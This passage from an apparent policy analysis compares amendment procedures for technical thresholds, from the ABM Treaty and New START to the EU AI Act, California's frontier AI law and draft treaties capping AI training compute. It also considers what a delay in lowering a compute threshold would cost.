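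By 1996 the administration accepted that the line for slower interceptors was a substantive change. It then seemed ready to argue that Congress had already approved the line, because another defence law used the same figures (5 km/s and 3,500 kilometres). This argument was weak because those figures were only part of the agreements, and Congress had not seen the rest. In March 1997 the administration promised to send the agreements to the Senate.

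The administration held out longer over a memorandum that named Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty. It pointed out that the limits would stay the same, since the four countries would share one defensive site. Opponents replied that the memorandum gave rights to new parties and changed the territory the treaty covered. They also worried that the United States would need the agreement of four countries instead of one to change the treaty again.

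The Senate won this dispute in May 1997 by making its approval of unrelated changes to a treaty on conventional forces in Europe conditional on a promise to submit the memorandum. In a message released by the White House (1997), Clinton gave the promise but objected that recognising successor states was the president's job. The promise also affected the speed limits, because the two agreed statements could take effect only at the same time as the memorandum.

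Some senators wanted a debate on the memorandum so they could attack the whole ABM Treaty, which they considered obsolete. Others supported the treaty but wanted to protect the Senate's constitutional role.

### Why the agreements never took effect

Clinton decided not to send the agreements to the Senate until Russia's parliament had approved START II, a 1993 treaty on further nuclear cuts. The Duma, the lower house, put off its vote several times, including after American air strikes on Iraq in December 1998 and Yugoslavia in March 1999, according to the Arms Control Association. It approved START II on 14 April 2000, by 288 votes to 131.

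The Russian law, reproduced in FAS's *START II* (2000), added its own condition that Russia would not finish ratifying START II until the United States had ratified the 1997 missile defence agreements. Russia's upper house approved those agreements five days later, by 112 votes to 15 (FAS's *The Plenary Session of the Federation Council of the Federal Assembly* (2000)).

Clinton still did not submit them. By then his administration was seeking larger changes to the ABM Treaty. It probably also expected to lose a Senate vote, since 34 senators could have defeated the agreements and 22 had signed a letter against its approach in 1995. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia abandoned START II the next day. *Senate Executive Report 111-6* also cites the Duma's condition as the reason formal talks on a further treaty never began.

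The Senate therefore never rejected the agreements. But because it insisted on a vote, senators who opposed the ABM Treaty could threaten them, and the Duma's condition then made START II depend on them too. Even if ratified, the agreements might not have lasted long, because Bush wanted a national missile defence that the ABM Treaty would still have prohibited.

### Who decides whether a number is technical?

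The Senate had a strong case on the speed limits, because a number that determines whether the Navy may build a weapon is a substantive limit, even if engineers can measure it precisely. The dispute over the successor states was more evenly balanced, since the memorandum kept the old limits but changed who had a say in amending them.

In its 1997 resolution on conventional forces, the Senate exempted changes to a map of restricted zones from a vote if they were "solely of a minor administrative or technical nature", according to Clinton's certification (White House, 1997), though someone still had to decide which changes were minor.

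When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it required the president to consult the chair and the senior minority member of its Foreign Relations Committee about whether certain proposed changes would need the Senate's consent. These included proposals to improve the treaty's effectiveness or to apply it to a new kind of weapon. The consultation had to take place at least 15 days before the commission considered the proposal. The two senators could object but had no veto.

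The Senate also named subjects the commission could not settle alone. Any new limit on missile defences or on long-range non-nuclear weapons would count as an amendment, even if the commission had agreed to it. For rail-mobile missiles, the commission could work out how the treaty applied, but the Senate would have to approve the result if it significantly changed the rights and duties attached to mobile launchers.

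Russia's parliament showed in 2000 that it could impose conditions too, so an American list would settle the question for only one country. For a compute threshold, both legislatures could approve a range when they ratified the treaty, for example from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The commission could then move the threshold within that range without asking them again, as long as both governments continued to attend its meetings.

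## How AI laws and draft agreements provide for changing thresholds

No treaty yet limits how much compute developers may use to train AI models. But the European Union and California have put compute thresholds into law, and each had to decide who could change its threshold. Researchers have also drafted treaties that would ban training above a set number of FLOP.

### The EU's delegated acts

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to identify models that may pose "systemic risk", and *Article 51* sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose model exceeds it must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of models above it, so the rules can still cover such a model when the threshold is outdated.

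Article 51 provides that the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is a rule that the Commission makes under a power that a law gives it. In its answers to common questions, the Commission lists the threshold among the parts of the Act that it can change without new legislation.

The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the steps. The Commission first consults experts chosen by each member state. After adopting the act, it notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Either can stop the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The act can take effect sooner if both say they will not object.

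This is tacit acceptance in which either Parliament or the Council can block the act, but neither can do so easily. Under the EU's founding treaties, Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote for the act. The Council needs 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. France and Germany would need 18 other governments to join them in blocking a threshold they opposed. Neither institution can substitute its own threshold, although either can revoke the Commission's power altogether.

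The procedure is the same whether the threshold rises or falls. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators by delegated act, so it could supplement the FLOP count with tests of ability. But the Commission sets out the method of counting FLOP in guidelines, which it can revise without a delegated act. As with the CITES resolution on elephants, a new counting method could therefore change which models exceed the threshold without giving anyone the chance to object.

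### Three years at 10^25

EU negotiators settled on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published an external study of it, which does not represent the Commission's position. In that study, *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They thought 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models it would capture, for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

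They also described reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it are that a regulator can examine only so many models and that society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous. The right direction depends on the threshold's purpose. It has to fall if it should catch every model above a fixed level of ability, but it has to rise as the largest training runs grow if it should catch only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues preferred.

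One of their suggestions was to tie the threshold to the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. According to Erben and colleagues, training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about a year and a half and 64- to 125-fold in three years. A threshold that had grown at that rate since December 2023 would now be close to 10^27 floating-point operations.

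The AI Act gives some support to this approach, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. But a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP does not become safer when a competitor trains a larger one. Limited staff is a good practical reason to raise the threshold, but it is not evidence that the risk has fallen.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. It preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules because the Commission could change the threshold by itself.

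Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were about to exceed it. The AI Act's official text of 27 July 2026 includes the simplification law's changes, but the threshold is still 10^25. The Commission seems to have announced no change since then.

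A procedure that could finish in three to six months has apparently produced nothing in the more than two years since the Act took effect. As with the unlisted species and nerve agents, the delay comes before anyone makes a proposal. Only the Commission can start the process, and its duty to act has no deadline. A deadline would help anyone who took the Commission to court. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by missing the deadline for a delegated act on hormone-disrupting chemicals. Without a deadline, anyone who sued over the AI threshold would have to show that a change had become "necessary", which would be hard because experts disagree about whether the threshold should be raised or lowered.

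### California and the American executive order

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each year from January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update these definitions. The factors it must consider include thresholds in federal law and international standards, and whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will apply to them.

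The department can only recommend a change to the threshold, and the legislature must pass a new statute to make it. Ordinary California statutes take effect the following January, so a change recommended in early 2027 would probably not take effect before January 2028. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the threshold by regulation from 2027.

The federal government tried delegation first. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to replace this provisional number with technical conditions and update them regularly. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before the department finished them. Such an order lets an official change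 a threshold quickly, but a new president can remove it just as fast.

### Three draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and regulating those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2025) argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. A draft treaty on the book's website covers training limits in Article IV and revision in Article XIV.

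Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a longer draft in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, and much of the wording on training is the same in both drafts. The main difference is who controls the threshold. In the table, post-training means further training of a model after its first, most general phase.

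| | Miotti | The book's treaty | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training |
| Oversight above | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Who proposes a change | Not stated, then a future agency | Technical Secretariat | Technical body, through its Director-General |
| Who must agree | Not stated | Majority of the Executive Council | The United States and China |
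| How fast | Conference at least once a year | No time limit | At once for 30 days if urgent, otherwise no time limit |
| Special rule for loosening | "Compelling evidence" of safety before lifting the ban | None for the threshold itself | None |

Miotti's draft treaty provides for a yearly conference in an article called "Threshold Revisions", but the conference only has to "review" the Moratorium Threshold. The article describes the thresholds as "imperfect proxies that will be updated over time" but doesn't specify how the parties would agree on an update. Another article would make an international agency responsible for adjusting both thresholds, but the parties promise only to negotiate "in good faith" to create it. Judging by the draft's summary, none of its 14 articles covers amendments. Until the agency existed, the Vienna Convention's default rule would probably apply, so a lower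 Moratorium Threshold would bind only the states that accepted it.

This draft treats tightening and loosening the limits differently. The thresholds are meant to come down over time, on the assumption that dangerous systems will need less and less compute. The agency could lift the ban only with evidence that it could safely build human-level and superintelligent AI.

The unit is a more immediate problem. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, the treaty would miss most AI training, which uses shorter numbers. Wassenaar's formula for computers has much the same gap. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting the total operations in the format the developer used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The technical body in their draft agreement could also propose changes to the definition.

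### A silence clause with a universal veto

Under Article XIV of the book's treaty, the secretariat "may change specific definitions and implementation methods" if a majority of the Executive Council agrees. Article IV applies this power to the bans at 10^24 and 10^23 FLOP, but does not expressly apply it to the 10^22 FLOP threshold above which states must report training runs. The secretariat could perhaps change that threshold too, by treating it as an implementation method.

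A "fundamental" revision of an article's purpose needs a full amendment. A third of the parties must support the amendment before the rest will consider it, and all parties must then accept it. If the council recommends a proposal, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. This closely resembles the silence procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention, except that no later conference vote can overcome an objection. One state out of 150 could therefore block an amendment permanently, just as it could by refusing to accept it under the ordinary rule.

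The parties could easily disagree about which procedure applied. Raising the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP looks like a change of detail. Raising it to 10^27 would permit models that use a thousand times as much compute, and a worried government could fairly call that a fundamental revision. *Article XIV* does not specify who would decide whether a change was one of detail, which needs a council majority, or a fundamental revision, which needs every party's consent.

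The voting rules also make it easier to raise the limit for everybody than to grant a narrow exemption, which the drafters presumably didn't intend. *Article IV* lets the agency exempt activities such as medical technology from the ban, but only by a two-thirds vote of the council. On a council of 15, an exemption for a medical model would need 10 votes, while raising the limit for everybody would need eight.

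### Thirty days, then two vetoes

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives each member of the council a veto. The United States and China would be the only members at first, though the council could expand. Other states could join the treaty, and the council might invite some of them to take part in its debates, but they would have no vote on the threshold. Scher and colleagues argue that any workable agreement has to include both countries and that having few decision-makers makes adapting it easier.

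The draft lets the Director-General change a threshold "immediately in the case where inaction poses a security risk". The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. This is the only text compared here under which a new threshold could become binding within a day. The South Pacific fisheries commission's emergency measures also expire, but the members themselves must adopt them.

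The emergency power allows the Director-General to raise or lower the limit, but the Director-General would nearly always use it to lower the limit, because it is hard to see how failing to permit larger models could be a security risk. A Director-General might argue that defenders urgently needed a better model, but a special exemption would be a more natural way to provide one. The council can recall the Director-General, but this probably requires both countries' agreement, so neither country could do it alone in response to an unwelcome cut.

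Either country could still end the cut by withholding its approval for thirty days. The old threshold would then return, which would favour whichever country wanted to go further, because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues would slow that improvement by also restricting research on better algorithms.

Article III leaves two important points open. The first is whether the Director-General could issue the same order again after thirty days, which would turn a short emergency order into a lasting rule. The second is whether an ordinary change needs the approval of both council members or takes effect unless one of them vetoes it. Requiring approval would be consensus, while a veto rule would be closer to tacit acceptance. If China, for example, didn't respond to a proposed cut, the cut would fail under consensus but take effect under the veto rule.

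The Director-General's emergency power also covers the largest group of chips that a state may leave unmonitored. This is sensible because that limit and the threshold for banned training runs depend on each other. The draft sets the chip limit at 16 of Nvidia's H100s or their equivalent. Erben and colleagues report that large training runs typically achieve 20 to 60 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed. At that efficiency, 16 H100s would take between three and ten years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP. If the council lowered the threshold to 10^23 and changed nothing else, the same chips could reach it in four to twelve months.

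The technical body would monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and could propose a new limit based on how capable these models were becoming. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but they note that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

### From 10^24 to 10^27

The proposals also differ widely in where the threshold should start. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that only four set a number. These were the draft by Scher and colleagues and three others from 2025: a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

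| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 |

The thresholds for a ban differ by a factor of a thousand. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be illegal under the first two proposals and would need a licence under the other two. Miotti's threshold rose a thousandfold between the 2023 draft and *A Narrow Path*. If people who all want a ban propose such different thresholds, governments with different interests will probably find it hard to agree on the first one, and perhaps on each later one too.

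The limits on speed complicate revisions further. At the fastest speed that *A Narrow Path* allows, a developer would need just over three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Few developers would run a training job for that long, so raising the FLOP limit alone would change little. Under Aguirre's speed limit, the same run would take about 116 days.

Inspectors must also be able to enforce a lower threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites and other methods can find most openly built sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalent chips, but that detection gets much harder below that size. A site with 100 such chips fits in a 12-metre container and shows no distinctive cooling equipment. At ordinary efficiency, those 100 chips would need roughly six to nineteen months to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only three to eight weeks to reach 10^23. The parties could quickly agree to the lower number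 and still have no reliable way to verify compliance.

### When may the limit rise?

The three draft treaties contain little about loosening their thresholds. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses loosening for an agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps training compute. The cap can rise once a test, called a "relaxation condition", is met. Finke expects the cap to rise in several steps and treats the end of the agreement as the last step. None of the earlier treaties in Finke's survey, which range from a 1922 limit on warships to the Montreal Protocol, specifies conditions that would end it for all parties.

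Finke grades seven approaches on four qualities. Accuracy means the condition is met only when the danger has fallen. Verifiability means the parties can tell whether it has been met. Sovereignty means a state can still change its mind, and precedent means similar clauses have worked before. Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
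|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

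A fixed date is easy to check, but developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the last months preparing to train much larger models. Anyone who wants to keep the cap can manipulate a test based on incidents by causing an incident. Such a test also provides little evidence about the larger models that the cap has prevented. Its "high" grade for verifiability seems generous, since Finke admits that people may disagree about whether an AI system or its user caused the harm.

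"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. One condition for raising the cap could require a capable model to withstand a fixed amount of testing by people trying to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A condition based on the first test alone would have raised the cap too early.

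Appointing a council of experts would not remove the difficulty. Governments might differ from the experts in how they weigh unemployment against extinction, or in how cautious they are. They would then see the council's decision as a loss of control and might refuse to join.

Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions later. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then have to agree to them. A state could withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Four months is about how long the fastest builder of a large AI data centre has taken. The notice period is meant to let the signatories stay ahead if a state outside the agreement began to catch up.

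The recommended approach is the only one without a grade for accuracy, the quality that matters most to Finke, because nobody can grade conditions that do not exist yet. The recommendation mostly postpones the hard question for five years, giving AI companies and governments time to organise around it.

The default if the parties then disagree matters more than the grades. If they cannot accept the proposed conditions, they "may agree" to extend the cap by two years or to end it. Finke doesn't say what follows if they cannot agree on either option, but an agreement with a five-year term would presumably expire. A single government that wanted to resume large-scale training could then do so by refusing every proposal. By contrast, the whaling commission's zero limits stay in force until three-quarters of the votes favour a change. As a possible variation, Finke suggests letting a chosen group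 of signatories approve the next phase, which would remove the veto from everyone outside that group.

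## What the cases share and where they differ

The draft AI treaties borrow from amendment procedures that governments have used for decades. The table compares the seven regimes. Most of the lags run from the date a proposal goes to the parties. The whaling lags run from a later date, when the commission notifies governments of a vote, and the New START lags run from signature because its commission negotiated in private.

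| Regime | Who adopts a change, and by what majority | Who can block it | Can a state opt out? | Does it bind? | Shortest lag the rules allow | One observed lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARPOL | Environment committee, two-thirds of parties voting | Over a third of voters; after adoption, a third of parties or half of world tonnage | Yes | Yes | 22 months | Just over 22 months (North-East Atlantic control area, due September 2027) |
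| CITES | Conference, two-thirds of parties voting | Over a third of voters | Yes | Yes | About 8 months through a conference, 6 by post | 251 days (most changes from Samarkand) |
| Whaling commission | Commission, three-quarters of votes cast | Over a quarter of voters | Yes | Yes | 90 days | 108 days (1949) |
| Montreal Protocol (adjustments) | Meeting of the parties, by consensus or by two-thirds with a majority in each of two groups | Over a third of voters, or half of either group | No | Yes | About 12 months | At least 14 months (adjustments of December 1995) |
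| Chemical Weapons Convention | All parties by silence; if one objects, the Conference by two-thirds | Over a third of voters at the Conference | No | Yes | About 9 months with the usual 180-day wait | 600 days (first Novichok proposal) |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Plenary, by consensus | Any member | Not needed | No | One yearly round, then national law | 12 months (2005 computer limit, in the United States) |
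| New START | Joint commission, both governments | Either government | No | Yes | None after signature | None after signature (all eight published agreements) |

The South Pacific fisheries commission works much like the whaling commission, except that a panel reviews every objection.

A change that no state strongly opposes takes about as long as the rules require. MARPOL's new control area will take about a week more than the minimum, and the 1949 whaling rules took 18 days more. The size of the required majority seems to matter much less than the waiting periods. A whaling rule and a CITES listing both become binding about three months after a vote, while a MARPOL amendment takes sixteen months, even though the whaling commission requires the largest majority of the three. The Novichok listing, the most disputed of the changes with an observed lag, took more than twice the minimum.

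### Where the argument goes

Governments fight over burdensome changes under all of these rules, and opponents often begin by denying that the change is technical. Opponents of the Net-Zero Framework's fund made this argument, as did American senators about the 1997 missile-defence line. It appeals to opponents because, if they win it, the change moves to a slower procedure and they don't have to defeat its content in a vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention rules out this argument for its lists of chemicals, since every change to them must use the simplified procedure, and governments argued instead about which nerve agents to add.

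The ozone limits only partly fit this pattern. Ending the use of CFCs was expensive, yet the parties tightened the schedule twice by consensus. *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (Helfer 2007) points out that the main manufacturers had developed affordable substitutes, and a fund paid developing countries' extra costs. Whether a costly change provokes a fight therefore also depends on who pays and whether anyone compensates them.

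Opt-outs and vetoes change when and where the conflict happens. A veto brings it forward to the negotiations or pushes it outside the agreement, as when most Wassenaar members introduced similar chip controls without Russia. An opt-out postpones the conflict until after the vote, as when the United States later pressed Japan to give up its whaling objection. Where states have neither, as under the Montreal Protocol, they bargain over money, exemptions and dates before the decision. Two governments can settle a matter in a joint commission and still face a fight over it in their parliaments.

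A veto benefits the objecting state while the argument continues, because the old number stays in force. A state that has opted out, by contrast, faces criticism and perhaps trade measures from the others.

### Research across many treaties

Seven cases are too few to show how treaties behave in general. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2020) uses a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, rather than famous examples. About half of the agreements had provisions for settling disputes, but fewer than a third of the environmental ones did. Across the whole sample, 70 per cent let states withdraw, and 19 per cent had escape clauses, which let a state suspend some of its duties in difficult circumstances.

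The typical agreement in the sample also had a limited duration, which gives the parties another way to update its numbers, by renegotiating them when it expires. This is risky if relations between them have worsened, as the end of New START showed. The book covers duration, withdrawal and disputes much more than amendment, so it offers little help in choosing between, for example, tacit acceptance and a binding vote.

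*Flexibility provisions in multilateral environmental treaties* (Boockmann and Thurner, 2006) examined 400 environmental treaties and supplementary agreements, with amendment rules as a main subject. It found that treaties that let a majority adopt an amendment typically also require ratification, so that governments don't lose much control. The paper describes a trade-off between easier amendment and stronger commitment. Its measure of flexibility combines rules on amendment with rules on arbitration, so the effect of amendment rules alone is hard to see. The study also left out treaties without such rules, so it can't compare treaties that have them with treaties that don't.

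The later survey of 691 environmental agreements made that comparison, and it also sorted 491 amendment procedures into four families.

| Adoption | Can a state stay out of the change? | Share of procedures | Median number of parties | Average amendments by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By majority | Yes | 39% | 38 | 2.75 |
| By majority | Only by leaving the treaty | 6% | 30 | 1.40 |
| By consensus or unanimity | Yes | 20% | 13 | 0.62 |
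| Only with every party's consent | No | About a third | 8 | 0.87 |

Parties made the most amendments where a majority could adopt a change and unwilling states could stay out of it. But those treaties also tend to have the most members, and perhaps larger secretariats and more business. A count of amendments gives a corrected form the same weight as a ban on a major industrial chemical, and it doesn't show how long either took.

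The survey found that treaties that include the United States or Russia were more likely to require every party's consent. Powerful states apparently prefer not to be outvoted. The flexible procedures in the first row have therefore had most of their success in treaties where power was more evenly spread than it would be in an AI agreement.

Two other studies suggest that a treaty's subject and institutions may matter as much as its voting rule. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a conference paper covering 647 agreements, found more amendments in those that restrict economic activity. The proposed explanation is that such restrictions strengthen interest groups that want further rules. For example, a company that has already switched to a cleaner product has reason to want its competitors to do the same. A simpler possible explanation is that agreements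 restricting economic activity have more details that go out of date. A study of 371 environmental agreements found that parties more often adapted agreements with strong institutions and those that many states had joined after the start. All the regimes in the first table have a standing body or a regular meeting, so they provide no evidence of what happens without either.

### Binding states that did not agree

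Helfer calls lawmaking nonconsensual if it binds a member state that has not ratified or otherwise actively accepted the new obligation. By that definition, tacit acceptance and binding majority votes are both nonconsensual. In one of Helfer's main examples, the 15 members of the United Nations Security Council ordered all 191 UN member states to make financing terrorism a crime, less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The order's main provisions came from a convention that only four states had ratified.

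A rule of this kind applies to states that would never have accepted it voluntarily. But a government that did not want the rule is more likely to break it, and other states have few ways to enforce it. Helfer thinks the usual reply, that governments accepted the procedure when they joined, does not address this practical problem, because they may still find a later rule too burdensome to obey.

The risk depends on what a state can gain by cheating. In Helfer's account, fighting terrorism is mostly a problem of assurance. States want to do their part if they trust others to do theirs, because the weakest country gives attackers somewhere to operate. Pollution is harder, since each state does best if everyone else cuts emissions and it does not. A binding rule then needs support, such as benefits reserved for states that comply or pressure from powerful governments. An AI threshold probably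 poses a problem more like pollution, at least among governments that think larger models would give them an advantage.

*The Decay of Consent* (Krisch, 2014) examines whether international law has turned away from state consent in antitrust, climate change and terrorism financing. It finds that the law kept much of its consensual character in all three fields, but that governments increasingly bypassed it through informal and unilateral arrangements, which relied less on consent and were often markedly hierarchical. On this view, a small state's right to refuse an amendment may give it little protection, because powerful states that fail to get their way in a treaty can act outside it.

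The export controls that followed Russia's vetoes fit Krisch's description well, and so does the rarity of binding votes in the environmental survey. Only 16 of the 491 procedures surveyed could bind a state that refused an amendment but stayed in the treaty. Most of the 16 covered narrow or minor matters. A few treaties allowed binding votes on important matters, but as of 2015 the parties had never amended those treaties.

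The parties to the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention reached consensus on the ozone adjustments and the Novichok listing, so those decisions do not show how a government would behave after losing a vote on something it cared about. This weakens what otherwise looks like better evidence for Helfer, since both treaties bind every party to important technical changes. Helfer recognised the limitation in 2007, writing that states had used nonconsensual environmental lawmaking only where they largely agreed, and that nobody had tested it on states that were fundamentally divided. The Net-Zero Framework might have tested it, but its opponents won an adjournment first.

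### The 2024 health amendments

The International Health Regulations, which set out countries' duties during disease outbreaks, provide a more recent test. The World Health Assembly, made up of the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopts amendments. An amendment binds every party that does not reject it or enter a reservation by a deadline. The procedure covers both the articles and the annexes, so a party that opposes a change gains little by arguing that it is not technical, because the party can reject the change either way.

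Even uncontroversial amendments used to take effect slowly. In 2014 the Assembly updated an annex to recognise that yellow fever vaccination protects people for life, but the change did not take effect until July 2016 because the rules required a 24-month wait after notification. In 2022 the Assembly shortened the wait for later amendments to 12 months and the time for rejecting them from 18 months to 10.

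The next revision was much more contentious and began with a broad set of American proposals in January 2022. Governments submitted more than 300 amendments. They disagreed about money, technology transfer and fair access to medicines, and the package they adopted by consensus on 1 June 2024 was far smaller than the one they had started with. The adopted text added a top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee of member states to help implement the rules. It took effect on 19 September 2025.

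The contested package took effect less than 16 months after adoption, compared with more than two years for the vaccine update, because its waiting period was shorter. The conflict over the package showed in the nearly two and a half years of negotiation before the vote and in the rejections after it.

Eleven states rejected the amendments. The United States did so on 18 July 2025, one day before its deadline, although its own proposals had set off the revision. The health secretary and the secretary of state presented the decision as a way to "fight for Americans in the international system" (Kennedy and Rubio, 2025, *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy*). Argentina, Israel and Italy also seem to have had political reasons, mostly to do with sovereignty. The other seven said they needed their parliaments' approval first and would then withdraw their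 rejections.

WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization*, written after Palestine joined in December 2025, shows the amendments in force for 184 of 197 parties. Germany is no longer listed among the states that rejected them, so it has presumably completed its approval. Three of the 13 remaining parties, Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, were not among the eleven states that rejected the 2024 package in time. They had refused the shorter timetable of 2022, so the old 24-month wait applied to them until September 2026.

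Coverage of 93 per cent is a good result for a disputed change, though every party, including the United States, counts equally in that figure. Four governments used the opt-out to refuse the new rules, and seven used it to get more time. Shortening the deadline sped up the process for most states but probably caused some of those seven rejections. MARPOL's option of requiring express approval would have let the same governments wait without formally refusing. If WHO declares a pandemic emergency, it will be using a level of alert that the remaining objectors have not accepted.

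### Easy matters and quick procedures

Simplified procedures may look fast because governments use them for easy matters, which is the purpose of their scope limits. A procedure can therefore have an excellent record even if it saves no time itself.

Suppose a treaty's parties make 100 changes. Eighty are easy and take one year under any procedure, while 20 are hard and take five. The parties send 75 easy changes and five hard ones through the quick procedure, and the other five easy and 15 hard ones through full amendment. The average is 1.25 years for the quick procedure and four years for full amendment. The quick procedure appears more than three times as fast, even though the choice of procedure doesn't affect how long any change takes.

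Comparisons between treaties can overstate the effect of flexible rules, because governments that trust one another are more willing to accept such rules and would probably find changes easier to agree on anyway. Proposals that fail or never get started are also largely missing from the evidence. Wassenaar does not publish the ones its members block, and a count of CITES amendments leaves out every species that no government put forward. Calling a change routine because it passed quickly would make the argument circular, so it is better to ask beforehand whether the change would put burdensome new duties on states that oppose it.

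Comparisons within one institution reduce the problem. For instance, the ozone treaty's 1990 London adjustments took effect 17 months before the amendment adopted with them. Most of that gap came from waiting for ratifications, but the amendment also added new chemicals and created a fund, so parliaments may have had more to examine.

The shipping conventions provide stronger evidence, because IMO's amendments often never took effect under explicit acceptance but generally take effect within two years under tacit acceptance. The change in procedure probably explains the difference, since the organisation and the kind of rule stayed much the same and ship safety is unlikely to have suddenly become much less controversial.

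Tacit acceptance therefore seems to save time after adoption, probably years in a large treaty. There is no comparable evidence that it saves time before adoption, the stage at which governments held up the Net-Zero Framework.

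## Which procedure would suit an AI threshold

If governments use a compute threshold to keep AI models below some level of ability, they will have to lower the threshold repeatedly, perhaps every year, as algorithms improve. None of the seven regimes has faced quite this task. The ozone parties came closest when they replaced the CFC schedule twice in five years, but they knew the limit would eventually be zero.

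Lowering the threshold would achieve little without the United States and China, even if every other state accepted the change, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries. Each cut would also forbid previously legal training runs, and most of the burden would fall on the same two countries.

Delay in lowering an AI threshold is unusually hard to repair, because a lower threshold does nothing about a model that somebody has already trained. A fish stock, by contrast, can recover from a year of overfishing. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a state may be unable to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Training such a model may take 10,000 chips or more, but a few are enough to run it.

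### What a delay costs

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, a lag of L years lets the capability that developers can reach at a fixed threshold drift by:

drift = g^L

A drift of four means that a training run at the threshold now produces a model that would have taken four times as much compute when the lag began.

Suppose training efficiency triples each year (g = 3) and runs above 10^24 FLOP are banned. Over MARPOL's minimum wait of 16 months after adoption, the drift is 3^(4/3), or about 4.3. A legal training run could then match one that used to need 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025. Over the 600 days that the first Novichok proposal took, the drift is about 6.1.

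Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a factor of roughly 2 to 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 50. The table applies three values of g to the observed lags of the seven regimes.

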